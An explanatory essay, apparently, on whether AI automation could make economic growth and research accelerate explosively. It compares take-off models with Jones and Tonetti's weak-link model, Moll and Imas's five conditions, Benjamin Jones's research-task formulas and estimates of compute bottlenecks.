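Researchers have few long records for estimating these rates. Some of the best come from chess engines, because programmers can measure an engine's strength by making it play thousands of games. A chess engine does one job with fixed rules, so its history may be a poor guide to systems that must write software, design experiments and understand language.

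It is also hard to separate the effect of adding researchers from that of adding computing, because AI companies expanded both at the same time. If much of the progress came from larger experiments, adding AI researchers without more computing would achieve less than these estimates imply.

However, the model counts only improvements in efficiency, which let developers run more copies of an equally capable AI system. Ord points out that automated researchers could also make their successors more intelligent. He therefore considers such models something of a lower bound on how fast AI could improve, though nobody has a good way to measure intelligence for this purpose.

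### When more researchers might not help

In some growth models, research cannot take off even if AI can do every task. Trammell and Korinek describe one group in which progress depends on experiments that must be done one after another. In these models, adding researchers raises growth only up to a ceiling, and automating research brings the economy closer to that ceiling without raising it. This amounts to a λ close to zero, which fits the American data about as well as a high β does.

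Research may also need information that only the wider economy can provide. Large language models learned from the vast amount of text on the internet. If further progress depends on what people learn through their work, millions of AI researchers could have to wait for new data. Growth in output would then limit growth in ideas, much as it does when AI automates research but not production.

Competition could also weaken the incentive to do research. A company pays for research because it expects to profit from an invention until a rival makes a better one. If AI sped up invention a lot, each invention would be profitable for less time, and companies might spend less on the parts of research that still needed people. Aghion and colleagues built a model in which partly automating research slows growth for this reason. But this effect depends on private companies funding research for profit,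 and governments could offset it by funding more research themselves.

None of these possibilities rules out a take-off. AI systems might run experiments in simulation, or find ways to run steps in parallel that people do in sequence. The historical estimates of β can't show whether AI systems will do either.

### Whether tasks can substitute for one another

The 13% threshold also depends on how well AI's work can make up for a shortage of human work. Davidson and colleagues assume in their main calculation that the elasticity of substitution, σ, is 1. If AI does 13% of research tasks, each 1% increase in AI labour then raises research effort by about 0.13%, however much AI labour there already is. A millionfold increase in AI labour therefore raises research effort about sixfold, even if the number of people doing the other 87% of tasks doesn't change.

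But with a σ of 0.5, the value that Korinek and colleagues use for Anthropic's scenarios, even unlimited AI labour would raise research effort by only 15%.

History gives some reason to prefer the lower value. Davidson and colleagues take their assumption from a 1998 model by Joseph Zeira, in which automation raises both economic growth and the share of income going to machine owners. Aghion and colleagues point out that machines took over many tasks during the twentieth century, yet both stayed fairly stable in the United States. If automating 13% of tasks were enough to make growth explode, one might expect earlier waves of automation to have had a more visible effect.

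A defender could reply that earlier machines did not improve themselves, so automating factories or farms did not create the same feedback. This is reasonable, but it applies less well to computers, which took over a lot of calculation in science and engineering, including chip design, without making growth accelerate.

Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks are important, and call their result "a statement about possibility". In an extension to the model, they find that growth can still explode when σ is below 1 if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. But with σ below 1, automating a fixed share of tasks would not be enough unless that share were 100%.

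## The case that growth will accelerate, but slowly

Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti of Stanford accept that automation could eventually make growth explode. Their model includes the loop behind the take-off argument, but it also treats tasks as weak links, so the work that machines can't yet do holds back everything else. In their simulations, growth speeds up for at least 50 years, but if automation continues at its historical pace, the change is small for the first few decades.

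### An economy of weak links

In 1986 the space shuttle Challenger exploded because cold weather had made its rubber seals, called O-rings, brittle. According to Conversable Economist, the accident helped inspire the economist Michael Kremer's theory that one failed step can ruin the value of all the others.

Jones and Tonetti apply the same logic to the whole economy. They describe production as a fixed list of essential tasks. Either people or machines can do each task, and firms choose whichever is cheaper. Inventions change how people do these tasks but don't add new ones. Farmers have always had to till the soil, for example, first by hand, then with an ox and plough, and now with a tractor.

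Jones and Tonetti set the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, at 0.3. With that value, doubling the output of tasks that make up half the economy raises total output by about 25%. If σ were 1, the same change would raise it by 41%.

They have two reasons for choosing a low value. The first comes from studies of how easily firms can substitute machines for workers. The average estimate in one review of many such studies is 0.3, and more recent estimates range from 0.4 to 0.7. These figures should be higher than σ because they also reflect firms' ability to hand whole tasks over to machines.

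The second reason comes from spending on computers. A chip now has about 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. Yet the share of American business income that goes to computers rose only from about 3.7% to 4.3% in the late 1990s, and has since fallen to 3.0%. A σ below 1 would produce this pattern, because the price of computing power would fall faster than firms increased their use of it.

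### How much past growth came from automation

A firm replaces a worker with a machine once the machine becomes as cheap, so the switch itself saves almost nothing and adds almost nothing to growth. Automation contributes to growth later, because machines improve faster than people do. If a machine's productivity grows 3.6% a year faster than a worker's, its productivity relative to the worker's doubles in about 20 years.

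Jones and Tonetti therefore divide TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = baseline + capital's share of income × (improvement of machines − improvement of people)

The baseline covers people getting better at their tasks and all other influences, such as changes in how well the economy allocates resources. Capital's share of income measures how much of the economy's work machines do. In American private business from 1950 to 2023, the baseline was −0.1% a year, capital's share averaged 35%, and machines improved 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people. Together these account for TFP growth of about 1.2% a year.

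Jones and Tonetti then calculate what would have happened if machines had kept improving but had never taken over any task that people still did in 1950. Better machines would have made the same set of tasks ever cheaper, so capital's share of income would have fallen almost to zero instead of rising to 42%. As that share fell, improvements in machines would have contributed less to growth. By this calculation, the economy would have lost at least 87% of its TFP growth.

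The loss is smaller for individual industries, at 28% for agriculture since 1950. If automation had stopped in 1987, motor vehicle manufacturing would have lost 57% of its later growth, retail and software 50%, and computer manufacturing 20%. Some of the difference arises because a freeze in 1987 has had less time to reduce growth.

Jones and Tonetti estimate that machines did about a third of tasks in private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023. Growth did not speed up over that period; it took continual automation to keep it steady. This is consistent with the offset view, but in their model automation can speed up.

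### What infinitely good software would add

Even if AI could do some tasks infinitely well at no cost, weak links would limit the gain. Jones and Tonetti derive a simple formula for the size of that gain.

Divide all tasks into two groups with outputs X₁ and X₂. When σ is below 1, total output Y follows this equation:

Y^(−r) = a₁ × X₁^(−r) + a₂ × X₂^(−r), where r = (1 − σ) ÷ σ

The constants a₁ and a₂ reflect how important each group is. Because the exponents are negative, a group's term gets smaller as its output grows. If AI makes the first group infinitely productive, that group's term falls to zero.

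In competitive markets, each group's share of GDP equals its term's share of the right-hand side. If the first group earns a share s of GDP, removing its term leaves 1 − s of the original total. Solving for output then gives:

new GDP ÷ old GDP = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

| Work that AI does infinitely well | Share of GDP | Gain if σ = 0.2 | Gain if σ = 0.3 | Gain if σ = 0.5 | Gain if σ = 0.75 |
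|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Software | 2% | 0.5% | 0.9% | 2% | 6% |
| Half of all paid labour | 33% | 11% | 19% | 50% | 238% |
| Half of all inputs | 50% | 19% | 35% | 100% | 700% |

Software makes up about 2% of American GDP, so infinitely good software would make the country about 2% richer if σ were 0.5. The second row roughly represents all cognitive work, meaning anything a remote worker could do on a computer. For a σ of 0.3, Jones and Tonetti report a gain of 18%, slightly below the exact result. Spread over 20 years, this gain would add a little under 0.9 percentage points to annual growth.

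Jones gives a similar figure in the published version of "A.I. and Our Economic Future". According to Conversable Economist, he calculates that GDP would rise by 19% if AI replaced all cognitive labour and such labour made up half of all inputs. This matches the formula with a σ of 0.2.

The formula omits two effects that could make the gain much larger. It holds the output of all other tasks fixed, although AI would free many office workers to do them. If they raised that output by 10%, GDP would rise by another 10%. The formula also leaves out growth from new ideas, although AI that could do all cognitive work would do a great deal of research.

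### Two simulations of the future

Jones and Tonetti's simulations include both effects. In them, research uses the same mix of people and machines as the rest of the economy, so machines take over research at the same pace as production. Ideas get harder to find about as steeply as Bloom and colleagues estimate, with a β of 3. New ideas improve machines much more than they improve people, who get better at their tasks by only 0.5% a year.

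The first simulation continues the historical pattern of automation in private business. The second applies the much faster pattern of the computer industry to the whole economy.

| | Historical pattern | Whole economy like computers |
|---|---|---|
| How much faster machines improve than people | 3.6 points a year | 9.5 points a year |
| Growth at the start, in 2020 | 2.0% | 4.2% |
| Later growth | 2.5% by 2075 | 6.1% by 2030 and 9.6% by 2040 |
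| Income compared with constant 2% growth | 13% higher in 2060 | 2.4 times as high in 2040 |
| Explosive growth | Not this century | Before 2060, unless some tasks stay human |

The 13% figure is probably a little too high for 2060. If growth rises gradually from 2.0% in 2020 to 2.5% in 2075, income reaches 13% above trend only around 2075. The paper is marked as preliminary. Either date supports the conclusion that the gains would be small for decades.

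The dates in the second simulation also shouldn't be taken literally, because its economy already grows by 4.2% in 2020, about twice the long-run American rate of 2%. The figures are better read as growth of 6% after ten years of automation at the computer industry's pace, and nearly 10% after 20 years. If that pace had begun in 2026, the explosion would come in the 2060s.

Jones and Tonetti run each simulation with three assumptions about the distant future: machines eventually do every task, 3% of tasks always need people, or the share of human tasks keeps shrinking without reaching zero. Their examples of work that people will probably do for decades include running a kindergarten classroom and rewiring an old building. If the historical pattern continues, all three assumptions produce nearly identical growth for the next 75 years, so today's growth statistics can't show which is right.

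If some tasks always need people, growth eventually slows to about the rate at which people improve at those tasks. Society would still be far richer. At a σ of 0.3, doing 95% of tasks infinitely well would raise output to about 3.6 times its old level.

### Why growth can explode and still take decades

In the case where human tasks dwindle but never vanish, the outcome depends on the strength of the feedback between ideas and output. Jones and Tonetti measure it as:

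feedback = (λ ÷ β) × (effect of ideas on people + (s ÷ (1 − s)) × effect of ideas on machines)

Each effect is the percentage improvement from 1% more ideas, and s is capital's long-run share of income, about 0.36. On the historical pattern, 1% more ideas makes people 0.5% better at their tasks and machines about 4.1% better, so the feedback is 0.95. In the computer simulation, machines improve by about 10% and the feedback is 2.06.

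Growth explodes if the feedback is above 1. Below 1, it settles at a constant rate:

long-run growth = feedback × population growth ÷ (1 − feedback)

With a feedback of 0.95 and population growth of 1% a year, long-run growth is 19% a year. So even the slow simulation eventually approaches growth far above any rate a rich economy has sustained, but it takes a very long time to get there. The 19% figure is also sensitive to the feedback, and would fall to 9% if the feedback were 0.90.

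In the computer simulation, a simplified calculation predicts an explosion after about 23 years. The full model predicts one after nearly 40, because people still do some essential tasks until then, and those tasks hold back the rest.

### How reliable the numbers are

The calculations depend on how quickly machines have taken over tasks, which no official statistics record. Jones and Tonetti asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool to list 100 to 150 essential tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken over each one in different years. They call this their "heroic measurement" and plan to repeat the queries many times to check whether the answers are consistent.

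Repeating the queries would reveal random errors, but not whether the answers are right. A language model may have little evidence of how far carmakers had automated windshield installation in 1957. It could make up a plausible trend instead, and would then produce much the same trend each time.

By ChatGPT's estimates, machines took over about 1.7% of the remaining human tasks in private business each year. Output per worker rises as a result, because workers can concentrate on the tasks that are left. At a σ of 0.3, this adds 1.7% ÷ 0.7, or 2.4% a year, to productivity growth. Jones and Tonetti's measure of labour productivity grew by 2.3% a year, so automation accounts for all of that growth and leaves −0.1% for the baseline.

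If the true automation rate was half as high, the effect is only 1.2% a year and the baseline rises to 1.1%, which is nearly all of TFP growth. Machines then improve only 0.1 percentage points a year faster than people, instead of 3.6, and little evidence remains that automation drove growth. Jones and Tonetti report this result but don't calculate a replacement for the 87%.

One reason to doubt the lower rate is that, in the software industry, it would mean machines improved a full percentage point a year more slowly than people. That is hard to believe of computers, but doubt about the lower rate doesn't establish that ChatGPT's estimates are right for the economy as a whole.

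The results also vary with σ. Freezing automation in 1950 would have reduced growth by at least 57% if σ is 0.1, and by 134% if it is 0.5, in which case productivity would have fallen. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), a summary of a talk that Jones and Tonetti gave in February, puts automation's share of past growth at "around half", a month before the 87% figure appeared.

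The forecasts have also changed. Jones and Tonetti forecast output 19% above trend by 2060 in an earlier draft and 13% in the March version. Jones's slides from May show slightly faster growth in the historical simulation. In the computer simulation, which he now calls "Moore's Law everywhere", growth reaches 7.3% by 2030 and 13% by 2040. Growth rises slowly in every version of the historical simulation, but the computer simulation has been revised so much that its dates are only a rough guide.

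### Whether automation can outrun the bottlenecks

Several critics object that the slow simulation leaves out what is new about AI. The blog Bayesian Investor points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, before AI systems that can learn many kinds of work had much effect on the economy. It expects robots to match people at general physical work by about 2030, and growth to reach at least 30% a year by 2040. It argues that a low σ stops mattering once people no longer do the tasks that hold back growth.

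Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, objects more broadly that the model contains nothing specific to AI, and that a growth economist would have recognised all its parts ten years ago. It has a single stock of ideas, so it can't represent AI research that mainly speeds up further AI research. It also spreads new ideas across all tasks, whereas companies would have strong reasons to aim their research at the bottlenecks.

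The point about AI research identifies a real gap, because the AI research loop produces most of the speed in the take-off models. The point about bottlenecks is weaker, because companies have always had a reason to automate their most expensive work, and Jones and Tonetti assume that they tend to do so. Any effect this had is already reflected in historical growth, which stayed near 2%.

A more direct reply comes from Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, who find that growth can explode despite weak links if AI takes over new tasks quickly enough. A fixed set of human tasks limits output, but the limit rises each time AI takes over another of them.

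Jones and Tonetti's equations can show how quickly that would have to happen. If capital's share of income is stable and other influences on productivity cancel out, growth in output per person is:

growth = improvement of people + (share of remaining human tasks that machines take over each year) ÷ (1 − σ)

The table uses a σ of 0.3 and assumes that people improve by 0.5% a year.

| Time for the remaining human tasks to halve | Share that machines take over each year | Growth per person |
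|---|---|---|
| 41 years (private business since 1950) | 1.7% | 2.9% |
| 17 years (the computer industry) | 4.2% | 6.5% |
| 10 years | 6.9% | 10.4% |
| 5 years | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| 3 years | 23.1% | 33.5% |

The first row is higher than actual growth because it omits other influences. Jones and Tonetti estimate that these reduced productivity growth by about 0.6 percentage points a year.

Growth of 10% a year would therefore require the whole economy, including hospitals and building sites, to automate more than one and a half times as fast as the computer industry did. Even then, the growth rate would be high but constant. For growth to explode, the halving time has to keep shrinking, or machines have to take over the last human tasks by some date. The machines would also have to keep improving quickly at the tasks they already do. Otherwise firms would spread their equipment over more and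 more tasks, leaving less for each.

The disagreement is thus mainly about how soon AI and robots can do most of the work that people still do, and less about the value of σ. Rapid progress in AI makes the computer industry's pace a doubtful upper limit for office work, but less so for physical work and work that depends on personal contact. Jones's slides use driverless cars as a warning. Vehicles completed a desert race without drivers in 2005, but more than 20 years later most cars still need a driver.

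Jones expects something between his two simulations. In *AI与我们的经济未来*, the Chinese translation of "A.I. and Our Economic Future", Jones (2026) writes that growth could pass 5% a year if AI eventually removes nearly all the weak links. According to a disclosure in the translation, Anthropic approached him after he had finished the essay, and he has been on leave from Stanford since 30 June 2026 as a paid Anthropic employee.

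### Five conditions for double-digit growth

The economists Benjamin Moll and Alex Imas also expect growth to accelerate, and sooner than in Jones and Tonetti's slow simulation. In *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (2026), they suggest 4% to 5% a year as a reasonable baseline for the next 10 to 15 years and consider growth above 10% extremely unlikely. They stress that the uncertainty is enormous and that the baseline is not a forecast.

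They don't doubt the technology. In their view an explosion in AI's capabilities is already under way, and nothing in standard growth theory rules out double-digit growth. An undergraduate textbook model can produce it with innocent-looking numbers, because machines that replace workers remove the limit that a scarce workforce puts on growth. Their argument is that such models depend on five assumptions, all of which would have to hold in practice:

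1. Automation is fast and reaches the whole economy.
2. People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI doesn't cause cyber incidents that destroy economic value.
5. Technology advances explosively because AI automates research and development.

Jones and Tonetti's work is relevant to the first two. The halving times above show how fast automation would have to be, and the fall in computers' share of income shows why spending matters. If people spend less and less on whatever AI makes cheap, further progress there adds less and less to GDP. Moll and Imas expect spending to shift towards scarce physical inputs, messy jobs that are hard to automate, and services where customers value a human relationship.

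The third assumption might fail even if AI could produce everything. Companies build factories and data centres when they expect customers, and workers who lose their wages buy less. New investment could make up for lower consumer spending, but only if firms were confident of eventually selling what they made.

Weak links also make the fourth assumption more important. Jones notes that if a chain is only as strong as its weakest link, breaking a single link can do a lot of damage. An attack on the financial system could therefore cause great harm even while other parts of the economy were booming. Such harm wouldn't have to wait for progress on many tasks, as the benefits of AI do.

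The fifth assumption concerns automated research. Recent evidence favours the optimists more on this assumption than on the other four. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports on an assessment of Anthropic by METR, a group that evaluates AI systems. METR found that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed most of the speed-up to AI doing AI research, and found no sign of bottlenecks or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

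This is evidence of faster progress in one company's AI models. Moll and Imas's assumption requires explosive progress in technology generally, including in fields where research depends on laboratories, clinical trials and construction. Better AI would help in all of them, but doubling the pace of AI research could speed up other fields by much less.

Double-digit growth also may not need all five. *Explosive growth from AI automation* argued that cheap AI workers able to do most jobs could be enough, even without new ideas. If so, explosive progress in research would make fast growth more likely but wouldn't be essential.

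Requiring several conditions at once lowers the odds. If each of the five had an 80% chance of holding and they were independent, the chance of all five holding would be 33%. The combined chance would be higher than that because the conditions are related. If AI rapidly took over most work, for example, it would probably also do most research.

Even the baseline of 4% to 5% growth is a bold prediction. At that rate, income would double in about 15 years, and growth is unlikely to jump to that level immediately. If growth stayed at 2% for the first five years, it would have to average about 6% over the next ten for income to still double in 15 years. That is close to Jones and Tonetti's fast simulation and well above what the historical pattern of automation produces.

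### The bet on growth through 2033

Moll has bet money against explosive growth. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, agreed in August. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen win if US real GDP per person grows by at least 15% within a single year by the end of 2033, and Moll and Andrew Ho win otherwise.

The side betting on fast growth has staked $60,000 in total against $240,000. At those odds, the bet breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 20%. Those betting on fast growth need only think the chance is higher than that, and their opponents that it is lower, so the odds are weak evidence of what the participants expect.

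Under the terms, GDP per person must be 15% above its highest level in any quarter up to a year earlier, so a rebound from a deep recession wouldn't count as explosive growth. The population figure includes only people, even if official statistics later count AI systems.

The bet's outcome will do little to show which of the slower views is right. Moll would win even if growth reached 14%, which would be faster than in any year since the Second World War. Moll would also win if the economy followed Jones's "Moore's Law everywhere" simulation, in which growth is 7.3% in 2030 and explodes within decades but does not come close to 15% by 2033.

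## How far tasks that AI cannot do limit automated research

The arguments for a take-off and for slow acceleration rest on similar equations, and both allow growth to explode once machines can do everything. They differ on what happens before then, while AI can do only some research tasks.

Amodei, who expects very fast progress, suggests in *Machines of Loving Grace* that the limits on automated research be analyzed in terms of "marginal returns to intelligence". Extra intelligence speeds up research only until something else becomes scarce, just as an air force with no spare planes gains little from recruiting pilots. Benjamin Jones (2025) borrows the phrase in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* and works out how large those returns could be.

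### Research as a list of tasks

Benjamin Jones models research as a set of tasks needed to reach a goal, such as a drug for a particular cancer or higher productivity in one industry. People can do all of the tasks, and machines, which include microscopes and particle accelerators as well as AI, can do some. A laboratory with a fixed budget assigns each task to people or machines, whichever cost less for the work done, and divides its money among the tasks to make progress as fast as possible.

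Three quantities then determine how much AI speeds up research:

- the share of tasks that AI can do
- how good it is at them for what it costs
- how strongly the remaining tasks hold back the rest

Jones measures the strength of bottlenecks with a parameter θ (theta), which converts to the elasticity of substitution by σ = 1 ÷ (1 − θ). His main examples use a θ of −1, which gives a σ of 0.5. A θ of −0.5 represents weaker bottlenecks and gives a σ of 0.67.

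A small increase in machines' productivity, such as 1%, speeds up progress by that percentage times machines' share of research costs. Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending in American and OECD data, which leaves about a third for machines, so a 1% increase speeds up progress by about a third of 1%. The gain shrinks as machines improve, because their share of costs falls.

In the extreme case where AI does its tasks infinitely well, his results reduce to one formula:

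largest possible speed-up = (1 ÷ u)^(1 ÷ (1 − σ))

Here u is the share of today's research budget spent on tasks AI still can't do. If AI becomes infinitely good at everything machines now do, but the two-thirds of the budget spent on people is unaffected, u is 2/3. With a σ of 0.5, progress becomes 1.5², or 2.25, times as fast. But the other third of the budget also includes buildings, materials and instruments. If AI covers only half of that third, u is 5/6 and progress is only 1.44 times as fast.

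The table applies the formula to these and other cases. Its σ = 0.3 column uses the value Jones and Tonetti chose for the whole economy.

| What AI does infinitely well | Budget share of other tasks (u) | Speed-up if σ = 0.3 | Speed-up if σ = 0.5 | Speed-up if σ = 0.67 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of the tasks machines already do | 83% | 1.3 times | 1.44 times | 1.7 times |
| All the tasks machines already do | 67% | 1.8 times | 2.25 times | 3.4 times |
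| Those, plus 25% of human tasks | 50% | 2.7 times | 4 times | 8 times |
| Those, plus 50% of human tasks | 33% | 4.8 times | 9 times | 27 times |
| Those, plus 90% of human tasks | 7% | 48 times | 225 times | 3,375 times |

These gains are larger than the 50% that the weak-link formula gives for the whole economy when AI perfects a third of all work and σ is 0.5. Once machine tasks cost nothing, the laboratory can spend the money it saves on hiring 50% more people, which raises the speed-up from 1.5 times to 2.25 times (1.5 × 1.5). Jones assumes that it can do so without driving up wages, because research is only about 3% of the economy. If every laboratory tried to expand at once and there were no more researchers to hire, the speed-up would be only 1.5 times.

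### Why breadth matters more than brilliance

Benjamin Jones defines transformative AI as AI that makes progress ten times as fast, roughly what the Industrial Revolution did to economic growth. With a σ of 0.5, AI would have to take over about half of the tasks that people now do in research. Below that share, it cannot reach that pace, however intelligent it is. The required share is 30% if σ is 0.67 and 70% if σ is 0.3.

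If AI took over 60% of human research tasks, just above the threshold, machines would still need to become roughly 100 times as productive as they are now to make progress ten times as fast. At 80%, a tenfold gain in productivity would be enough. Amodei's "country of geniuses" would consist of millions of AI systems, each working 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. On Jones's figures, even they could not speed up progress tenfold if more than about half of human research tasks had to happen outside the data centre.

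Automating more tasks without improving the machines doesn't achieve much either. Suppose machines do half of all research tasks today for a third of the budget, which implies that they do a given amount of work for a quarter of what people would cost. If they took over every remaining task at the same cost advantage, progress would become 2.25 times as fast, but if they cost as much on those tasks as the people they replaced, progress wouldn't speed up.

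This also affects how to read AI test scores, which are usually simple averages. An AI system that is 100 times as productive per dollar as a person on nine tasks out of ten, and equally productive on the tenth, has a simple average of about 90. In Jones's model, the relevant average is about 28, because the laboratory has to spend a growing share of its budget on the tenth task.

Jones suggests designing tests around research projects instead. One example, PaperBench, divides the work of replicating 20 machine-learning papers into 8,316 tasks that can be graded separately. The best AI system at the time could do 21% of them. That figure is now well out of date, but repeated tests of this kind could track the share of tasks AI can do, which is the model's most important input.

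### Where the estimate of bottlenecks comes from

The σ of 0.5 comes mainly from a study of human teams. In *Decoding team and individual impact in science and invention*, Ahmadpoor and Jones (2019) compared citations to a team's work with citations to each member's other work, and tested which kind of average across members best predicted the team's citations.

Suppose one scientist's papers typically receive 100 citations and a colleague's receive 10. A simple average would predict 55 for their joint paper, while the harmonic average, which gives more weight to the lower number, predicts 18. Doubling the stronger scientist's typical citations would raise the harmonic prediction only to 19, while doubling the weaker scientist's would raise it to 33.

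Ahmadpoor and Jones estimated θ separately for hundreds of scientific and technical fields. It was below zero in all of them and about −1 in the median field, which corresponds to the harmonic average.

This is good evidence that a weak collaborator holds a team back, but indirect evidence about AI, because the study varied the quality of people rather than machines. Benjamin Jones acknowledges this in a footnote and argues that the same principles apply. But team members differ from tasks, because two scientists may share many tasks, and a strong one can take over work that a weak one does badly. AI could also take over such work.

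The estimate also may not hold for infinitely capable AI, because it comes from ordinary teams. Scientists and inventors tend to team up with people whose work has a similar impact, according to the abstract reproduced in Marginal Revolution's *Watch out for the weakies!* (2019). Very unequal teams are therefore uncommon, but the calculations for infinitely capable AI concern the most unequal team possible.

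Jones offers other reasons to expect strong bottlenecks. His computer takes a minute to invert the matrix for a large statistical regression, which would take him a lifetime by hand, but economics hasn't advanced at anything like that rate. Telescopes and microscopes improved on human eyesight by a similarly huge factor. Computers also transformed some of the main tasks in particle physics, but people kept doing a large share of the important work, partly because new tools create new tasks.

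These cases rule out a σ well above 1, because research would then have exploded long ago. They don't show whether σ is 0.3 or 0.67, a difference that moves the threshold for a tenfold speed-up from 70% of human tasks to 30%. They also all involve tools that did a narrow set of tasks, and nobody disputes that such tools have limited effects. The dispute is over how many tasks AI will be able to do.

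### Why the first gains are the largest

All these speed-ups are initial effects. Because ideas get harder to find, Benjamin Jones expects a jump in AI's abilities to bring smaller gains in the long run than at first, both for the economy and for technologies such as computer chips.

With a β of 3, a 2.25-fold speed-up in research would raise productivity growth from 1% a year to 2.25%. Growth would then gradually fall back to 1%, leaving productivity about 31% higher than it would otherwise have been. Even the 225-fold speed-up would eventually leave productivity only about six times as high. For chips, where β is 0.2, the 2.25-fold speed-up would eventually give each chip 58 times as many transistors as it would otherwise have had.

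Jones also argues that AI could matter without being transformative. If it raised growth from 1.8% a year to 2.6%, which is his 1.44-fold speed-up, people would be about 50 times as rich after 150 years, compared with about 15 times at the old rate. But growth would stay at 2.6% for that long only if AI kept improving or taking over more tasks.

### Mathematics and software, drug trials and particle physics

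The share of tasks AI can do varies widely between fields, so a single figure for all research would be misleading. Benjamin Jones expects that a superintelligent system could multiply progress enormously in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking. The same system might speed up drug development and particle physics only modestly, because experiments take up much of the work.

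Google DeepMind's AlphaFold predicts the shapes of proteins very well, but this is one early step towards a drug. Researchers still have to find a compound that acts on the protein, check it for side effects and test it in cells, animals and people. In his 2026 talk, Jones compares research to a corridor of closed doors. AI can label many of the doors, but someone still has to find out whether what lies behind them is useful.

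Human judgement can be a weak link even in the early steps. Bazzichi, Riccaboni and Castellacci (2026), in *Bridging Distant Ideas*, report that AI helps drug discovery most in companies whose deep expertise lets them weed out its false leads. They also build a model in which AI at first makes it easier to combine ideas from distant fields, so companies aim for more radical inventions. Once automation passes a certain share of tasks, rivals in the model overtake each invention so quickly that companies may switch to safer, smaller improvements.

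Amodei accepts many of these limits. He lists the speed of the outside world, missing data, problems too chaotic to predict, human laws and habits, and the laws of physics. He points out that particle physicists have plenty of clever theories but too little accelerator data to choose between them. Superintelligence might not help much there, except by getting a bigger accelerator built sooner.

He is much more optimistic about biology. He estimates that about one major discovery a year, such as the gene-editing technique CRISPR, drives more than half of the field's progress. He thinks that with many more talented researchers, these discoveries could come at least ten times as often. As evidence, he notes that the same few people often make several of them. Some discoveries also could have come much sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR in bacteria since the 1980s, but took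 another 25 years to realize they could use it to edit genes.

This suggests that skill is scarce in biology, but it doesn't show how much faster treatments would arrive if there were more of it, since they also have to pass through trials. Amodei's claim is also compatible with Jones's formula. He assumes an AI that does nearly everything a biologist does, including designing experiments and directing laboratory robots or human assistants, so it would pass the threshold of half of human tasks. The two disagree mainly about how soon AI could do that much and how far it could get around the remaining limits, for example by replacing animal experiments with tests on cells.

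Jones's model may understate one of those limits, the time that experiments take. It treats every bottleneck as something a laboratory can buy more of, but more spending can't make a five-year study finish in two. If a drug takes ten years to develop and trials account for six of them, designing it instantly would make development at most 1.7 times as fast. Companies could run more trials at once and release more drugs each year, but where each experiment depends on the result of the last, the waiting time limits how fast research can advance. Ord makes a similar point about the time each generation of AI takes to produce the next.

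### Whether AI research can do without more computing

The fastest take-off scenarios depend on AI research, which requires a great deal of computing power as well as thought, because researchers have to test their ideas by training models. Epoch AI, a research group, estimates that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research computing in 2024, and final training runs only 10%. If the supply of chips is fixed, a million automated researchers may have to wait for their experiments to run.

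How much this matters depends on how well more or better research labour can make up for a shortage of compute. The table shows how much research effort rises when labour increases but compute doesn't, assuming the two initially account for equal shares of the cost.

| σ between labour and compute | 10 times the labour | 1,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No gain | No gain | No gain |
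| 0.5 | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 1 | 3.2 times | 32 times | No limit |
| 2.58 | 4.6 times | 330 times | No limit |

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, work out what this implies for an explosion driven by software alone, once AI can fully replace human researchers. If σ is above 1, progress explodes as long as β is less than λ, the parameter for duplicated work. If σ is below 1, it explodes only if β is negative. A negative β would mean that a fixed team of human researchers could already have set off an explosion, which Whitfill and Wu consider implausible.

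Whitfill and Wu then tried to estimate σ from the behaviour of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek. Between 2014 and 2024, computing became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay. If the companies responded by increasing compute per employee by a larger percentage than the change in relative prices, σ is above 1. This method gave a σ of 2.58, which would make compute easy to replace.

Whitfill and Wu's second method gave the opposite result. An idea that works in a small model may fail in a large one, so researchers may need experiments close to the size of the best current models. The second method counted how many experiments of that size a company could run, instead of measuring its total compute. The estimate of σ became −0.10. The model does not allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labour would achieve nothing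 without more experiments.

The two results conflict because one uses the price of compute, which fell, and the other uses the price of a frontier experiment, which rose. If compute costs half as much as before but a frontier model needs four times as much of it, a frontier experiment costs twice as much. Companies spent a growing share of their money on compute over the decade. This suggests that they were substituting compute for people if the first price is the right one, or that they had to keep buying experiments despite the higher price if the second is.

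The data can't show which description is right. Whitfill and Wu had only 27 observations and no direct figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third of training compute, based on a news report about OpenAI in 2024. The Epoch AI estimate implies that research compute was nine times the compute used in final training runs, although the two sources may define research differently. Using the wrong ratio would matter little if the true ratio were constant, but if it changed, both estimates could be biased. The second is especially vulnerable, because assuming a fixed ratio amounts to assuming that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

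Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, call these findings inconclusive in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). They propose that AI companies randomly assign different amounts of labour and compute to research teams and compare the results. A cheaper version would vary AI labour instead of human labour. Companies could also ask their managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both, which would be cheaper still.

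### What the 2026 estimates add

Cunningham and colleagues also tried an approach that doesn't require σ. They measure AI's abilities on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one scale, and ask how much each extra point increases research effort. They roughly calculate that AI progress would keep accelerating without more chips or staff if each point increased research effort by at least 15%.

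Staff at Anthropic reported in 2026 that AI made them about four times as productive. Anthropic's models had gained 16 points since early 2025, when the effect was close to zero, so each point added about 9%. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overstated the effect, and faster work by people speeds up only part of the research, so the true figure is probably even further below the 15% threshold. But 9% is an average over more than a year in which AI's usefulness was rising quickly, so the figure for the latest models could be closer to 15%.

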